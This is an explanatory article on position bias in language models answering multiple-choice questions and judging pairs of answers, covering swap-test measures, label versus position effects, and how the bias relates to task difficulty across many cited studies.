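# Position bias in multiple-choice and pairwise judgements by language models, and its relation to task difficulty

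## What is position bias, and how is it measured?

Position bias is a language model's tendency to choose an answer partly because of where it appears in a list. For example, a strongly biased model asked to pick the largest planet might choose Jupiter when Jupiter is listed first, but Mars when Mars is listed first. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are multiple-choice exams. Developers also use models as judges to decide which of two answers by other models is better. Those verdicts are used in rankings and in selecting training data, so a judge that favours one position can distort both.

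One common explanation of position bias is that a model falls back on the first option when it cannot do the task. Testing this requires separate measurements for "first", "falls back" and "cannot do the task".

### How a model chooses from a list

A language model reads a text and computes a probability for every word or symbol that could come next. A multiple-choice prompt contains a question, a list of labelled options (usually A to D), and an instruction to reply with one label. The model might give A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10. Under greedy decoding, the program always outputs the most probable label, so it answers A every time even though A leads B only slightly. Under sampling, it draws a label at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it answers A in about 40% of runs. Setting the temperature to 0 gives greedy decoding, and setting it to 1 gives sampling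 from the unchanged probabilities.

Pairwise judging works the same way with two options. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges a newspaper article and two summaries of it, labelled Summary A and Summary B. The judge had to reply with A or B, even if the summaries seemed very close, and rate the difference from 1 to 3. Some prompts also allow a tie, which complicates the arithmetic. The formulas below assume a forced choice.

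In such prompts, the top option is always labelled A, so the basic measures cannot distinguish a bias towards the letter A from a bias towards the top position.

### Position and content

Position bias is any effect of an option's position on the choice when the content stays the same. The bias can favour the first option listed (first-option preference) or the last (last-option preference).

It helps to split a model's score for an option into parts. The content signal, written *d*, is the part that depends on which option is better. The position offset, written *b*, is the part that depends only on place. With two options, what counts is the lead of the first option over the last. If *b* is the advantage of standing first and *d* the advantage of being better, then

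- lead of the first option = *b* + *d* when the better answer stands first;
- lead of the first option = *b* − *d* when the better answer stands last.

A greedy model picks the first option whenever the lead is positive. With *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, the leads are 2.5 and −1.5, and the model picks the better answer in both orders. With the same *b* but *d* = 0.3, the leads are 0.8 and 0.2, and it picks the first option in both orders. So a model can have a position offset that never affects its choices.

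### Three meanings of "difficult"

Here, a task is difficult for a model when the content signal is small. This can happen in different ways, and *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) uses new and existing test sets to illustrate each one.

Researchers took 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and had Google's Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to set beside each correct one. When they removed the passages, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy, averaged over both orders of the two answers, fell from about 91% to about 68%. The questions still had correct answers, which a better-informed model could have found.

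**The two answers are too close to rank.** Here the researchers used pairs of long answers that human raters had scored differently, and 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit debating forum. In each Reddit pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind, and the other was the most similar reply in the thread that had not. Both replies may be good, and competent people could disagree about which is better. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging the Judges* that judges change their verdict more often when the order is swapped if the quality gap is small.

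In this case, neither option is correct. The researchers removed the correct answer and had Gemini 2 write two answers unrelated to the question, so knowledge can't help a model choose between them.

Labruna and colleagues treat all of these as degrees of "uncertainty". The single scale is convenient, but the account being tested is about models that *cannot do the task*, and only a question that the model usually gets wrong fits that description well. Even an excellent judge may be unable to choose between two excellent summaries, so uncertainty in that case doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

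A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the content signal is small. If a model strongly favours a wrong answer because of its content, it picks that answer wherever it appears. In the notation above, its *d* is large and negative, and its choices show no position bias. A model may also consistently prefer one of two irrelevant answers, perhaps the longer one, in both orders.

### The measures

The basic instrument is the swap test: a researcher asks for the same comparison twice, with the two options exchanged. Without ties, a swap test can end in only three ways. The judge prefers the same answer both times, or picks the first position both times, or picks the last position both times. Call the numbers of these outcomes *C*, *F* and *L*, and their total *N*. Then

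- flip rate = (*F* + *L*) / *N*
- position consistency = *C* / *N* = 1 − flip rate
- first-pick rate = (2*F* + *C*) / 2*N* = ½ + (*F* − *L*) / 2*N*

The flip rate is the share of swap tests in which the judge picks the same position both times and so changes its preferred answer. The first-pick rate is the share of all 2*N* individual choices in which the judge picks the first answer. In a consistent swap test, the judge picks the first position once and the last position once, because its preferred answer moves between them. An unbiased judge therefore has a first-pick rate of 50% in a swap design. If each question appears in only one order, an unbiased judge's rate can differ from 50%. For example, if the better answer comes first in 60% of cases, a perfect judge picks the first answer 60% of the time.

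Shi and colleagues, who tested 15 judges, added a measure of direction that they call preference fairness. It starts from the two kinds of flip and weights each count by its share of all flips:

raw score = *L* × *L*/(*F* + *L*) − *F* × *F*/(*F* + *L*)

The right-hand side simplifies to *L* − *F*. A rescaling then sets the lowest possible score to −1 and the highest to +1, which gives

preference fairness = (*L* − *F*) / *N*

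A score of zero means no position preference, a negative score means a preference for the first option, and a positive score means a preference for the last. With two options and no ties, the score equals 1 − 2 × the first-pick rate, so the two measures give the same information on different scales.

When questions have more than two options and a known correct answer, researchers often measure position bias by the accuracy spread, which is how much accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They measured accuracy with the correct answer at A in every question, then did the same for B, C and D.

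accuracy spread = highest of these accuracies − lowest

A model that always answers A scores 100% in the run where A is always correct and 0% in the other three, a spread of 100 points. On an ordinary exam with the correct answers evenly distributed, it would score 25%, and you couldn't tell why from the score alone. In the experiment, with models answering directly at temperature 0, the spread was 15.3 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A drawback of this measure is that a maximum minus a minimum can never be negative, so a small test set will produce some spread by chance alone.

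### Ten swap tests, worked through

Suppose two judges, P and Q, each take ten swap tests on pairs with a known better answer. Judge P prefers the same answer in both orders in six tests, and in five of those it prefers the better one. In three of the other four tests it picks whichever answer comes first, and in one it picks whichever comes last. Judge Q prefers the same answer in both orders in four tests, and in three of those it prefers the better one. In the other six tests, it picks whichever answer comes first in three and whichever comes last in three.

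| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times (*C*) | 6 | 4 |
| First position both times (*F*) | 3 | 3 |
| Last position both times (*L*) | 1 | 3 |
| First-pick rate | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Flip rate | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Position consistency | 60% | 40% |
| Preference fairness | (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2 | (3 − 3)/10 = 0 |
| Accuracy, better answer first | (5 + 3)/10 = 80% | (3 + 3)/10 = 60% |
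| Accuracy, better answer last | (5 + 1)/10 = 60% | (3 + 3)/10 = 60% |
| Accuracy spread | 20 points | 0 points |

Judge Q looks perfectly fair on the first-pick rate, preference fairness and the accuracy spread, yet swapping the options changes its verdict more than half the time. With two options, all three measures depend on the difference between *F* and *L*, which is zero here, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. Only the flip rate and its complement, position consistency, depend on the sum of *F* and *L*.

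Real judges come close to this. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini picked the first position both times in 15.4% of 1,200 swap tests and the last position both times in 11.7%. Its first-pick rate was therefore 51.9%, although its flip rate was 27.1%. Similar flip rates can also hide a difference in direction. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicated political science studies, one model flipped on 8.8% of pairs in a study where it leaned towards the last option, and on 8.5% in a study where it had almost no overall lean.

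### Telling bias from random inconsistency

Judge Q's record could reflect position biases that cancel out, if it favours the first position on some kinds of pair and the last on others. Its verdicts could also just be erratic. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would flip on half of all swap tests in the long run, and on six or more in about 38% of batches of ten.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often chance alone would make a judge flip, meaning that it chooses a different answer when the order is swapped. If a judge has a stable favourite in each pair and picks it with probability *p* on every run, whatever the order, it flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% for *p* = 0.9 and never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability *q* flips with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is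 never below 50%. In the paper's experiment, Google's Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, well above the 50% limit for chance. Qwen 2.5 flipped on 42.1%, which could come from either an erratic judge or a mildly biased one.

Repeated runs can show how much a judge's verdicts vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for their question. Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate, but it differs from the swap-test flip rate. The share varied widely between questions. Each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on at least eight questions, while on another eight, more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

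The verdict in a single swap test at temperature 1 can therefore flip for reasons unrelated to position. The study supports little beyond that, because it used only 29 questions and two judges from one company, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality. More importantly, the order of the answers varied at random across the 50 runs, so a judge that always chose the first option would split its votes about evenly between the two answers, as would a judge that chose at random.

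Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. But the paper uses "A" for the first-shown answer in one part and for GPT-4o-mini's answer in another, so the figure may partly reflect the model's bias towards its own answers. Yagubyan also raises this possibility.

A cleaner design also repeats each comparison with the options in the same order. If position has no influence, swapping the options should change the verdict as often as repeating the comparison unchanged. The rate of disagreement between identical runs is therefore the baseline for the flip rate, and a flip rate well above it suggests position bias.

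Shi and colleagues made this check with three runs per prompt at temperature 1. Their repetition stability is the share of runs that agree with the most frequent choice, averaged over prompts. Scores span a narrow range, because a judge choosing at random between two options would still average 0.75 over three runs. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on the benchmark MT-Bench, which means that two identical runs disagreed about 6% of the time, but it flipped on 18% of swap tests on the same benchmark. On a software-design benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku had a stability of 0.90 and a position consistency of only 0.23, so its choices differed roughly 20% of the time between identical runs and 77% of the time when the options were swapped. Its preference fairness was 0.75, so nearly all of the flips favoured the last option.

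Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times for 50 of their articles, this time with the summaries before the article. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical runs and flipped on 45% to 47% of swap tests, so almost all of its flips come from position. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical runs and flipped on 21% to 26% of swap tests, so random inconsistency could account for more than half of its flips. Even at the temperature of 0 used here, GPT-OSS-120b still samples while generating its reasoning, which can lead to a different verdict each time.

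## Is it the position or the letter, and is it always the first option?

A preference for a letter is hard to tell from a preference for a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of a system that answers questions from scientific papers, the system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 four-option questions. The developers then asked each question again with the option texts in other orders, leaving the labels A to D in place, and took a majority vote. Moving the texts can show that something besides content affects the choice, but not whether it is the letter or the position, because D is last in every version.

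### Pulling the label and the position apart

Experimenters have to separate label from position, which they can do by shuffling, replacing or removing the labels. The result of each change depends on what the model favours.

| Change to the prompt | If the model favours a label | If the model favours a position |
|---|---|---|
| Move the option texts, keep A to D in order | The same letter stays ahead | The same letter stays ahead |
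| Shuffle the labels (for example B, D, A, C) | Choices follow the letter | Choices stay at the old position |
| Replace the labels (for example with 1 to 4) | The preference changes or disappears | The preference stays |
| Remove the labels | The preference disappears | The preference stays |

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from Meta, whether short extracts from film reviews were positive or negative. With "(A) Negative" listed above "(B) Positive", the model classified 100% of the positive extracts correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. The model might have been favouring the positive label, the last option or the letter B.

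The researchers first swapped the meanings, so that (B) stood for "Negative". The model then favoured "Negative", which is evidence against a preference for pleasant answers. When they put the (B) line above the (A) line, the model still favoured (B), although it was now the first option. Llama 2 therefore had a label bias, which the first swap alone would have made look like a preference for the last option.

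When the researchers used the labels (P) and (N) instead, the model got 75% of the positive extracts and 96% of the negative ones right. Half of the extracts were positive, so overall accuracy rose from about 58% to about 86%. The model could therefore tell praise from criticism reasonably well. It had tended to answer (B) because its preference for that label was strong enough to outweigh the content.

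### The case for the label

The best-known argument that labels are the main cause comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models, including several versions of Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each label, they computed the model's accuracy on questions where that label was correct. They then took the standard deviation of these accuracies, which is zero if the model does equally well whichever label is correct.

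For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary labels and 5.1 with shuffled labels. In shuffled prompts the letter B can appear anywhere in the list, so preferences for a position average out and the remaining imbalance comes from the letters. Removing the labels reduced the standard deviation to 1.0. Across all 20 models, removing them lowered it on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points.

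Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a primary cause, and that position bias existed but was irregular. Removing the labels only reduced Llama 30B's imbalance from 8.5 to 7.0 points. It increased Llama 2 13B's imbalance from 7.5 to 9.6, which suggests that label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out in that model.

Labels may suppress a first-option preference in other settings too. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) looked at where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. With labels, Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and almost all models underused D. Without labels, the models shifted towards putting the correct answer first. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, so this is only indirect evidence about how models choose answers.

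One weakness in the argument that labels cause the bias is that removing them also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with a letter when there were labels, but had to write out the whole option without them. For the open models, the researchers switched from comparing the probabilities of the letters to comparing the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new answer format.

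The other weak point is the test with replaced labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation was 3.8 points with the digits 1 to 4, 6.8 with lower-case letters, and 8.1 with letters in brackets. The imbalance remained after every change, as it would if the model favoured a position, but also if it favoured one label in each set, say C among the letters and 2 among the digits. The standard deviation can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which option the model favours. The correction method the paper proposes removes both biases without separating them.

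A later test on a different model found that a larger share of the bias remained after removing the option labels. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, ran Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU and measured how far its choices departed from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for an even split. Removing the labels lowered the divergence from 0.0191 to 0.0101 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 67%. For small departures, the divergence grows with their square, so the departures themselves shrank by only about a quarter.

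The researchers also removed the labels and shuffled the options at the same time, and accuracy fell to 23.8%. They took this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. But a model that gets 67% of questions right without labels should not drop below the 25% expected from guessing just because the options were reordered. An error in matching replies to options seems more likely, so the low divergence in that condition (0.0018) is weak evidence about the model.

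### Taking the question away

When a model can see the question, its choices reflect both its knowledge and any bias toward a position or letter. Jeong and colleagues therefore also used prompts with no meaningful content, where only bias can guide the choice. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a similar test with a public bank of 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. Ovcharov showed the model only each question's four options and asked which was most likely to be correct.

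He wanted to find out whether models could recognise correct answers from their wording alone, so he needed to separate recognition from position bias. He took 400 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had failed to guess reliably and ran each one four times, placing the correct answer first, second, third and last in turn.

Suppose that a model ignores what the options say and picks position *j* with probability *q*<sub>j</sub>. When the correct answer stands at position *j*, the model is right exactly when it picks *j*, so its accuracy in that run is *q*<sub>j</sub>. The model must pick one of the four positions, so

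*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub> + *q*<sub>4</sub> = 1

The four accuracies therefore also sum to 1 and average 25%, however strong the bias is. If the sum is clearly above 1, the content of the options must have influenced the choice.

| | Amazon Nova Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four accuracies | 1.085 | 1.427 | 2.009 |
| Average accuracy | 27.1% | 35.7% | 50.2% |
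| Accuracy spread | 18.0 points | 52.8 points | 8.5 points |

Nova Pro's average accuracy is too close to 25% to show any recognition. GPT-5.6 recognised about half of the correct answers and had little position bias. Sonnet 4.6 recognised some correct answers but also had a position bias. It picked the last option 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%, so its accuracy was 65.0% when the correct answer was last and 12.2% when it was first.

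Ovcharov then tested whether these patterns depended on the letters by labelling the options in the same 400 questions with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, respectively. If the letter A had caused the low rate, the rate should have risen when the first option was labelled 1. Nova Pro's first-option rate also moved little, between 14.7% and 18.2%. Sonnet's preference for the last option did depend on the labels. It chose that option 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second" (a token is a unit of text, such as a letter).

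This is good evidence against Sonnet avoiding one particular letter. It could still be avoiding whichever label begins a series, because all three sets of labels ran in their usual order and the first option always had the first label. Shuffling the labels would separate this explanation from position bias.

The two studies also share no models, and Zheng and colleagues showed their models the questions. Their finding may well hold for the models of 2023 while Ovcharov's holds for Sonnet 4.6. The safest reading is that both biases exist and their relative strength differs between models.

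### A preference picked up from the prompt

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, which has 1,000 "questions" of five to twenty random words, each with four options of one to six random words. The correct option is picked at random, so knowledge doesn't help and accuracy should be about 25%.

The prompts also contained five worked examples, which are similar questions with the answers filled in. Benchmarks often include these to show the expected format. When the researchers moved the correct answer to a given position in the test questions, they moved it to the same position in the examples. If every example had the answer C, a model could therefore score highly by repeating C.

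All 13 open models did this to some extent. Average accuracy ranged from 40% for Ministral 3 8B to 95% for GPT-OSS-20B. A fixed preference for one position can't explain these scores, because it would average 25% over the four placements, just as in the legal exam. The models must have taken the pattern from the examples. GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the examples in its written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B averaged 67% without mentioning them.

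The researchers then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. The averages fell to between 27% for Gemma 3 27B and 54% for GPT-OSS-20B. Without letters, GPT-OSS-20B could only have been copying the position of the answers.

Nowak and colleagues tested changes to the answer format and the labels separately as well as together, and found that the format mattered more. This strengthens the doubt about label removal in the earlier experiments, which changed both at once. The comparison isn't exact, because NonsenseQA measures copying from examples and Zheng and colleagues used no examples in their main experiments.

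Five examples with the same answer position are an extreme case, but ordinary examples can also change a model's preference. In the 2023 experiments, Llama 30B avoided C when the prompt had no examples and favoured C when it had five. Position bias measured with examples in the prompt therefore depends partly on those examples.

### Which position do models favour?

The common account predicts that a model without the means to answer will pick the first option. Ovcharov recorded the choices of 19 models on 8,128 items with the question hidden, which removes most of what a model needs to answer. The options kept their published order and usual letters. The table shows the share of choices that went to each option for six of the models.

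| Model | First (A) | Second (B) | Third (C) | Last (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Pixtral Large | 10% | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |

Llama 3.1 8B behaved exactly as the account predicts. It scored 29.2%, above chance, because the correct answer was first in 29% of the items. But 16 of the 19 models chose the first option less than a quarter of the time, and 12 of them chose it less than 15% of the time, so most of the models tended to avoid it.

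A hidden question differs from a hard one because the prompt tells the model that it has to guess. Each letter also stayed in the same position in this part of the study, so some of the habits in the table may be preferences for a letter rather than its position.

Judges that compare two texts also differ in which position they favour. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, gave three judges pairs of news summaries in both orders and allowed ties. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these, the first both times in one, and followed neither pattern in 113. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, choosing it both times in 273 pairs and the first both times in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to balanced, at 68 and 38.

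The researchers also fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each judge favours one position. The fitted values imply that Haiku 4.5 prefers the later of two equally good summaries by odds of about 110 to 1, leaving ties aside. The odds are about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In these prompts the later summary always belonged to "Assistant B", so Haiku might favour the last position, the second position or the letter B. On the legal exam, with four options and no question, Haiku 4.5 chose B 44% of the time and D only 19%, which doesn't look like a general preference for the last option. A preference for the letter B, as in Llama 2, or for the second position would fit both results. But the tasks are very different, and nobody has shuffled the labels for Haiku in either.

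Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, avoided this ambiguity. Their judges read one text at a time and picked a score from a list of five, each with a description. The researchers rotated and reversed the list so that every score appeared equally often at every position. Each number moved with its description, so a judge biased towards 4s would still pick each position 20% of the time, and any departure from 20% reflects position.

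The experiment covered six open models and four datasets. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position in 27.8% of cases and the last in 16.8%, while Gemma 3 27B chose the first in 11.5% and the last in 31.4%. Each of these two models favoured the same position on all four datasets. Qwen3.5-27B had a weaker preference for the last position, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Xu and colleagues fitted separate terms for content, preference for particular scores, and position. The position term was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

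All six judges saw the same prompts, so the differences in direction come from the models. First-option preference is common, but a model that relies on position when the content gives it little to go on may instead favour the last option or one in the middle. Pooling results across models can hide these preferences completely. On SummEval, the six judges together chose the first position in 20.1% of cases, almost exactly the share expected from unbiased judges.

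## Does the bias grow as questions get harder?

If models choose by position when they cannot do a task, position should affect their answers little on easy questions and a lot on hard ones. One way to test this is to keep the questions the same and remove what a model needs to answer them.

### The same questions with the passage removed

Labruna and colleagues ran this test on their 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions. Five models answered each question with its passage, then without it, and then with two irrelevant answers in place of the original pair. The models saw every question twice, once with the correct answer as option A and once with it as option B, and had to reply with only the letter.

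Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent when the correct answer is listed first, then when it is listed second. The difference in percentage points is in brackets, and a positive difference means a preference for the first option.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 / 84.6 (+9.4) | 66.2 / 28.8 (+37.4) | 64.8 / 10.8 (+54.0) |
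| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8 / 90.7 (+1.1) | 69.5 / 66.2 (+3.3) | 41.1 / 59.0 (−17.9) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0 / 90.9 (+2.1) | 76.5 / 61.2 (+15.3) | 61.6 / 26.2 (+35.4) |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0 / 91.3 (+1.7) | 69.3 / 76.2 (−6.9) | 25.6 / 52.2 (−26.6) |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3 / 91.2 (+1.1) | 63.7 / 76.1 (−12.4) | 70.5 / 28.8 (+41.7) |

Neither answer in the last column is correct, but the scoring counts one of them as correct, so "accuracy" there only shows which answer the model picked.

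With the passage, the order made a difference of about two points or less for every model except Llama. Without it, the difference grew for all five models, and the average absolute difference rose from 3.1 to 15.1 points. As the common account predicts, Llama and Gemini 1.5 preferred the first option, and their preference grew stronger at each step. Gemini 2 moved towards the second option instead. Gemma and Phi-4 changed direction between the second and third columns, so neither consistently favours one position when the content gives little basis for choosing.

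The middle column also shows that difficulty and bias are only loosely related. Averaged over both orders, Gemma, Gemini 1.5 and Phi-4 got 68%, 69% and 70% of the questions right without the passage, so the questions were about equally hard for all three. But Gemma showed almost no position bias, Gemini 1.5 clearly favoured the first option, and Phi-4 favoured the second almost as strongly.

The first two columns differ in their instructions as well as in whether the model saw the passage, so some of the change between them may come from the wording. With the passage, the instruction was to choose the correct answer. Without it, the instruction was to choose the answer that seemed more correct, or the more plausible one if neither was right. The second and third columns share an instruction, so the changes of direction between them have some other cause. The first option was always labelled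 A, so any of these preferences could also be label bias.

### Is the growth exponential?

Labruna and colleagues write that the bias "grows exponentially" with uncertainty. Exponential growth means that the bias multiplies by the same factor for every equal step in uncertainty. Their experiment has only three levels of uncertainty (low, medium and high), and nothing shows that the two steps between them are equal. If you can choose the spacing freely, any three rising numbers will fit an exponential curve and a straight line equally well.

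If the steps between levels were equal, the averages would count against the claim. The mean difference rises from 3.1 to 15.1 points, a factor of 4.9, and then to 35.1 points, a factor of 2.3. The third level's questions also have no correct option, which makes them a different kind of task rather than a harder version of the same one. Without that level, only two data points remain.

### Replies that were neither A nor B

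Models sometimes gave invalid replies, meaning something other than a letter. With the passage, at most 37 of 7,609 replies were invalid in any condition. Without the passage, Llama gave 507 invalid replies when the correct answer came first and 2,026 when it came second. When both answers were irrelevant, Llama gave about 1,900 invalid replies in each order, and Gemini 2 gave about 1,700.

The paper does not explain how invalid replies enter the accuracy figures, but the last column of the table gives some evidence. A model with no reason to prefer either irrelevant answer should pick the first option equally often in both orders. Gemma, which gave almost no invalid replies, picked it 41.1% of the time in one order and 40.8% in the other. Llama picked the first option 64.8% of the time in one order. In the other order, it scored 10.8%, and 24.3% of its replies were invalid. If invalid replies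 count as errors, the remaining 64.9% went to the first option, nearly the same share as before. If the researchers had dropped them, the share would be 89.2%. The figures for both Gemini models also match when invalid replies count as errors. Phi-4's figures fit better if the researchers dropped them, but they are hard to interpret because its number of invalid replies rose from 420 to 1,448 when the order changed.

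So the accuracies in the table probably count invalid replies as wrong answers. For Llama without the passage, leaving out the invalid replies raises the accuracies from 66.2% and 28.8% to 70.9% and 39.3%. The difference shrinks from 37.4 to 31.7 points, which is still a large bias.

When the correct answer moved from first to second place, Llama's choices of the first option fell from 66.2% to 44.6% of all replies, but its choices of the second option rose only from 27.1% to 28.8%. Invalid replies accounted for nearly all of the difference. So the content of the answers had some influence, but mostly it led Llama to give an invalid reply instead of choosing the first option. Labruna and colleagues noticed that models often seemed to reject both answers, and they suggest offering "neither" as a third option in future tests.

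### Every model preferred the second reply in a debate

The researchers also gave the models the two sets of English texts that people had already compared: 14,346 pairs of rated answers (WebGPT) and the 807 pairs of Reddit replies (Winning Arguments). The table is laid out as before, with the better answer in place of the correct one.

| Model | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7 / 37.2 (+46.5) | 41.1 / 75.8 (−34.7) |
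| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 / 56.3 (+17.3) | 30.2 / 82.3 (−52.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 79.1 / 49.0 (+30.1) | 32.1 / 80.8 (−48.7) |
| Gemini 2 | 64.9 / 69.6 (−4.7) | 47.0 / 76.6 (−29.6) |
| Phi-4 14B | 78.8 / 50.5 (+28.3) | 17.8 / 82.0 (−64.2) |

All five models strongly favoured the second Reddit reply, including the four that had favoured the first WebGPT answer. Both tasks were hard for Llama, which averaged 60% on WebGPT and 58% on the Reddit replies, but it favoured opposite positions in the two tasks.

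Labruna and colleagues suggest that a model trained on online arguments, where a later message often rebuts or improves on an earlier one, may have learned to treat the second message as the stronger. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the Reddit and WebGPT tasks differ in more than their subject. The Reddit prompt left out the original post, asked about persuasiveness, and called the texts "Message 1" and "Message 2" instead of A and B. Rerunning the Reddit pairs with the labels A and B would show whether the labels matter, and putting the WebGPT answers into the persuasion prompt would show whether the instruction does.

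### Are order-sensitive questions the hard ones?

Another approach keeps the same questions and checks which answers change when the options are reordered. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) took this approach early on in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, testing two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and GPT-4. Their benchmarks included common-sense questions with five options and MMLU questions on algebra, chemistry and law. Accuracy differed by 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders, and the published version raised the upper figure to 85. They also found that an answer a model chose in every order was more likely to be correct.

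Part of that relationship is simple arithmetic. A model that changes its answer must be wrong in at least one of the orders. With two options, every flip produces one right answer and one wrong one, so

average accuracy ≤ 1 − flip rate / 2

A flip rate of 40% caps accuracy at 80%, whatever causes the flips. A more informative test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same model's answers.

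Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, used exam results for 451 three-option questions from a biopsychology course in Groningen, with an average of 268 students per exam. They had four open models answer each question in all six orders of the options, and counted a model as right if the correct option had the highest average probability across the orders.

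| Model | Accuracy | Same choice in all six orders, when right | Same choice in all six orders, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89.8% | 93.8% | 56.5% |
| Yi 34B | 84.3% | 56.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 75.1% | 32.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8% | 63.1% | 22.0% |

When the options were reordered, every model changed its answer much less often on the questions it got right. But Yi 34B was more accurate than Llama 3 8B and still changed its choices far more often, so a given level of order sensitivity doesn't correspond to the same level of difficulty in different models. On more than half of the questions it missed, Llama 3 70B gave the same wrong answer in all six orders, so it wasn't choosing by position on those questions.

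The link with difficulty for students was weak. Over the full set, the correlations between the share of students who chose each option and the share of orders in which a model chose it stayed below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For Mistral 7B and the correct option, the correlation was 0.25 with one wording of the instruction and 0.20 with another. The share of orders is also an imprecise measure of order sensitivity. A model that picks the same wrong option in every order scores zero for the correct one, the same as if it were extremely sensitive to order, even though the order had no effect.

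The same researchers followed this up in *Are You Doubtful?* (2024), with nine open models and three exams. They trained a statistical model to predict how many students would answer each question correctly. On an enlarged set of 819 biopsychology questions, always predicting the average gave a typical error of 0.167. Using order sensitivity reduced this to 0.154, and using the probability of the correct letter reduced it to 0.147. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, order sensitivity did slightly worse than the average, with an error of 0.316 against 0.311. Combining it with the wording of the question worked better. Adding order sensitivity to a simple word-frequency analysis of the biopsychology questions reduced the error from 0.148 to 0.138.

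These results reflect the gap between people and models more than the effect of position. A question that is hard for students can be easy for a model, and if a model is confident about every question, its confidence doesn't show which ones it finds hard.

A model's own confidence is a closer guide to what is hard for that model. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores each option directly instead of generating a reply, on 951 questions with three to twelve options, presented in several orders. In the third of the questions where Laya was least confident, its answer changed with the order 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. Its answer also changed 19.7% of the time for English questions and 36.4% for questions in twelve other languages, where the accuracy of this English model was close to chance. Another language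 model wrote and checked the questions, so the accuracy figures are uncertain, but counting changed answers doesn't require knowing the right ones.

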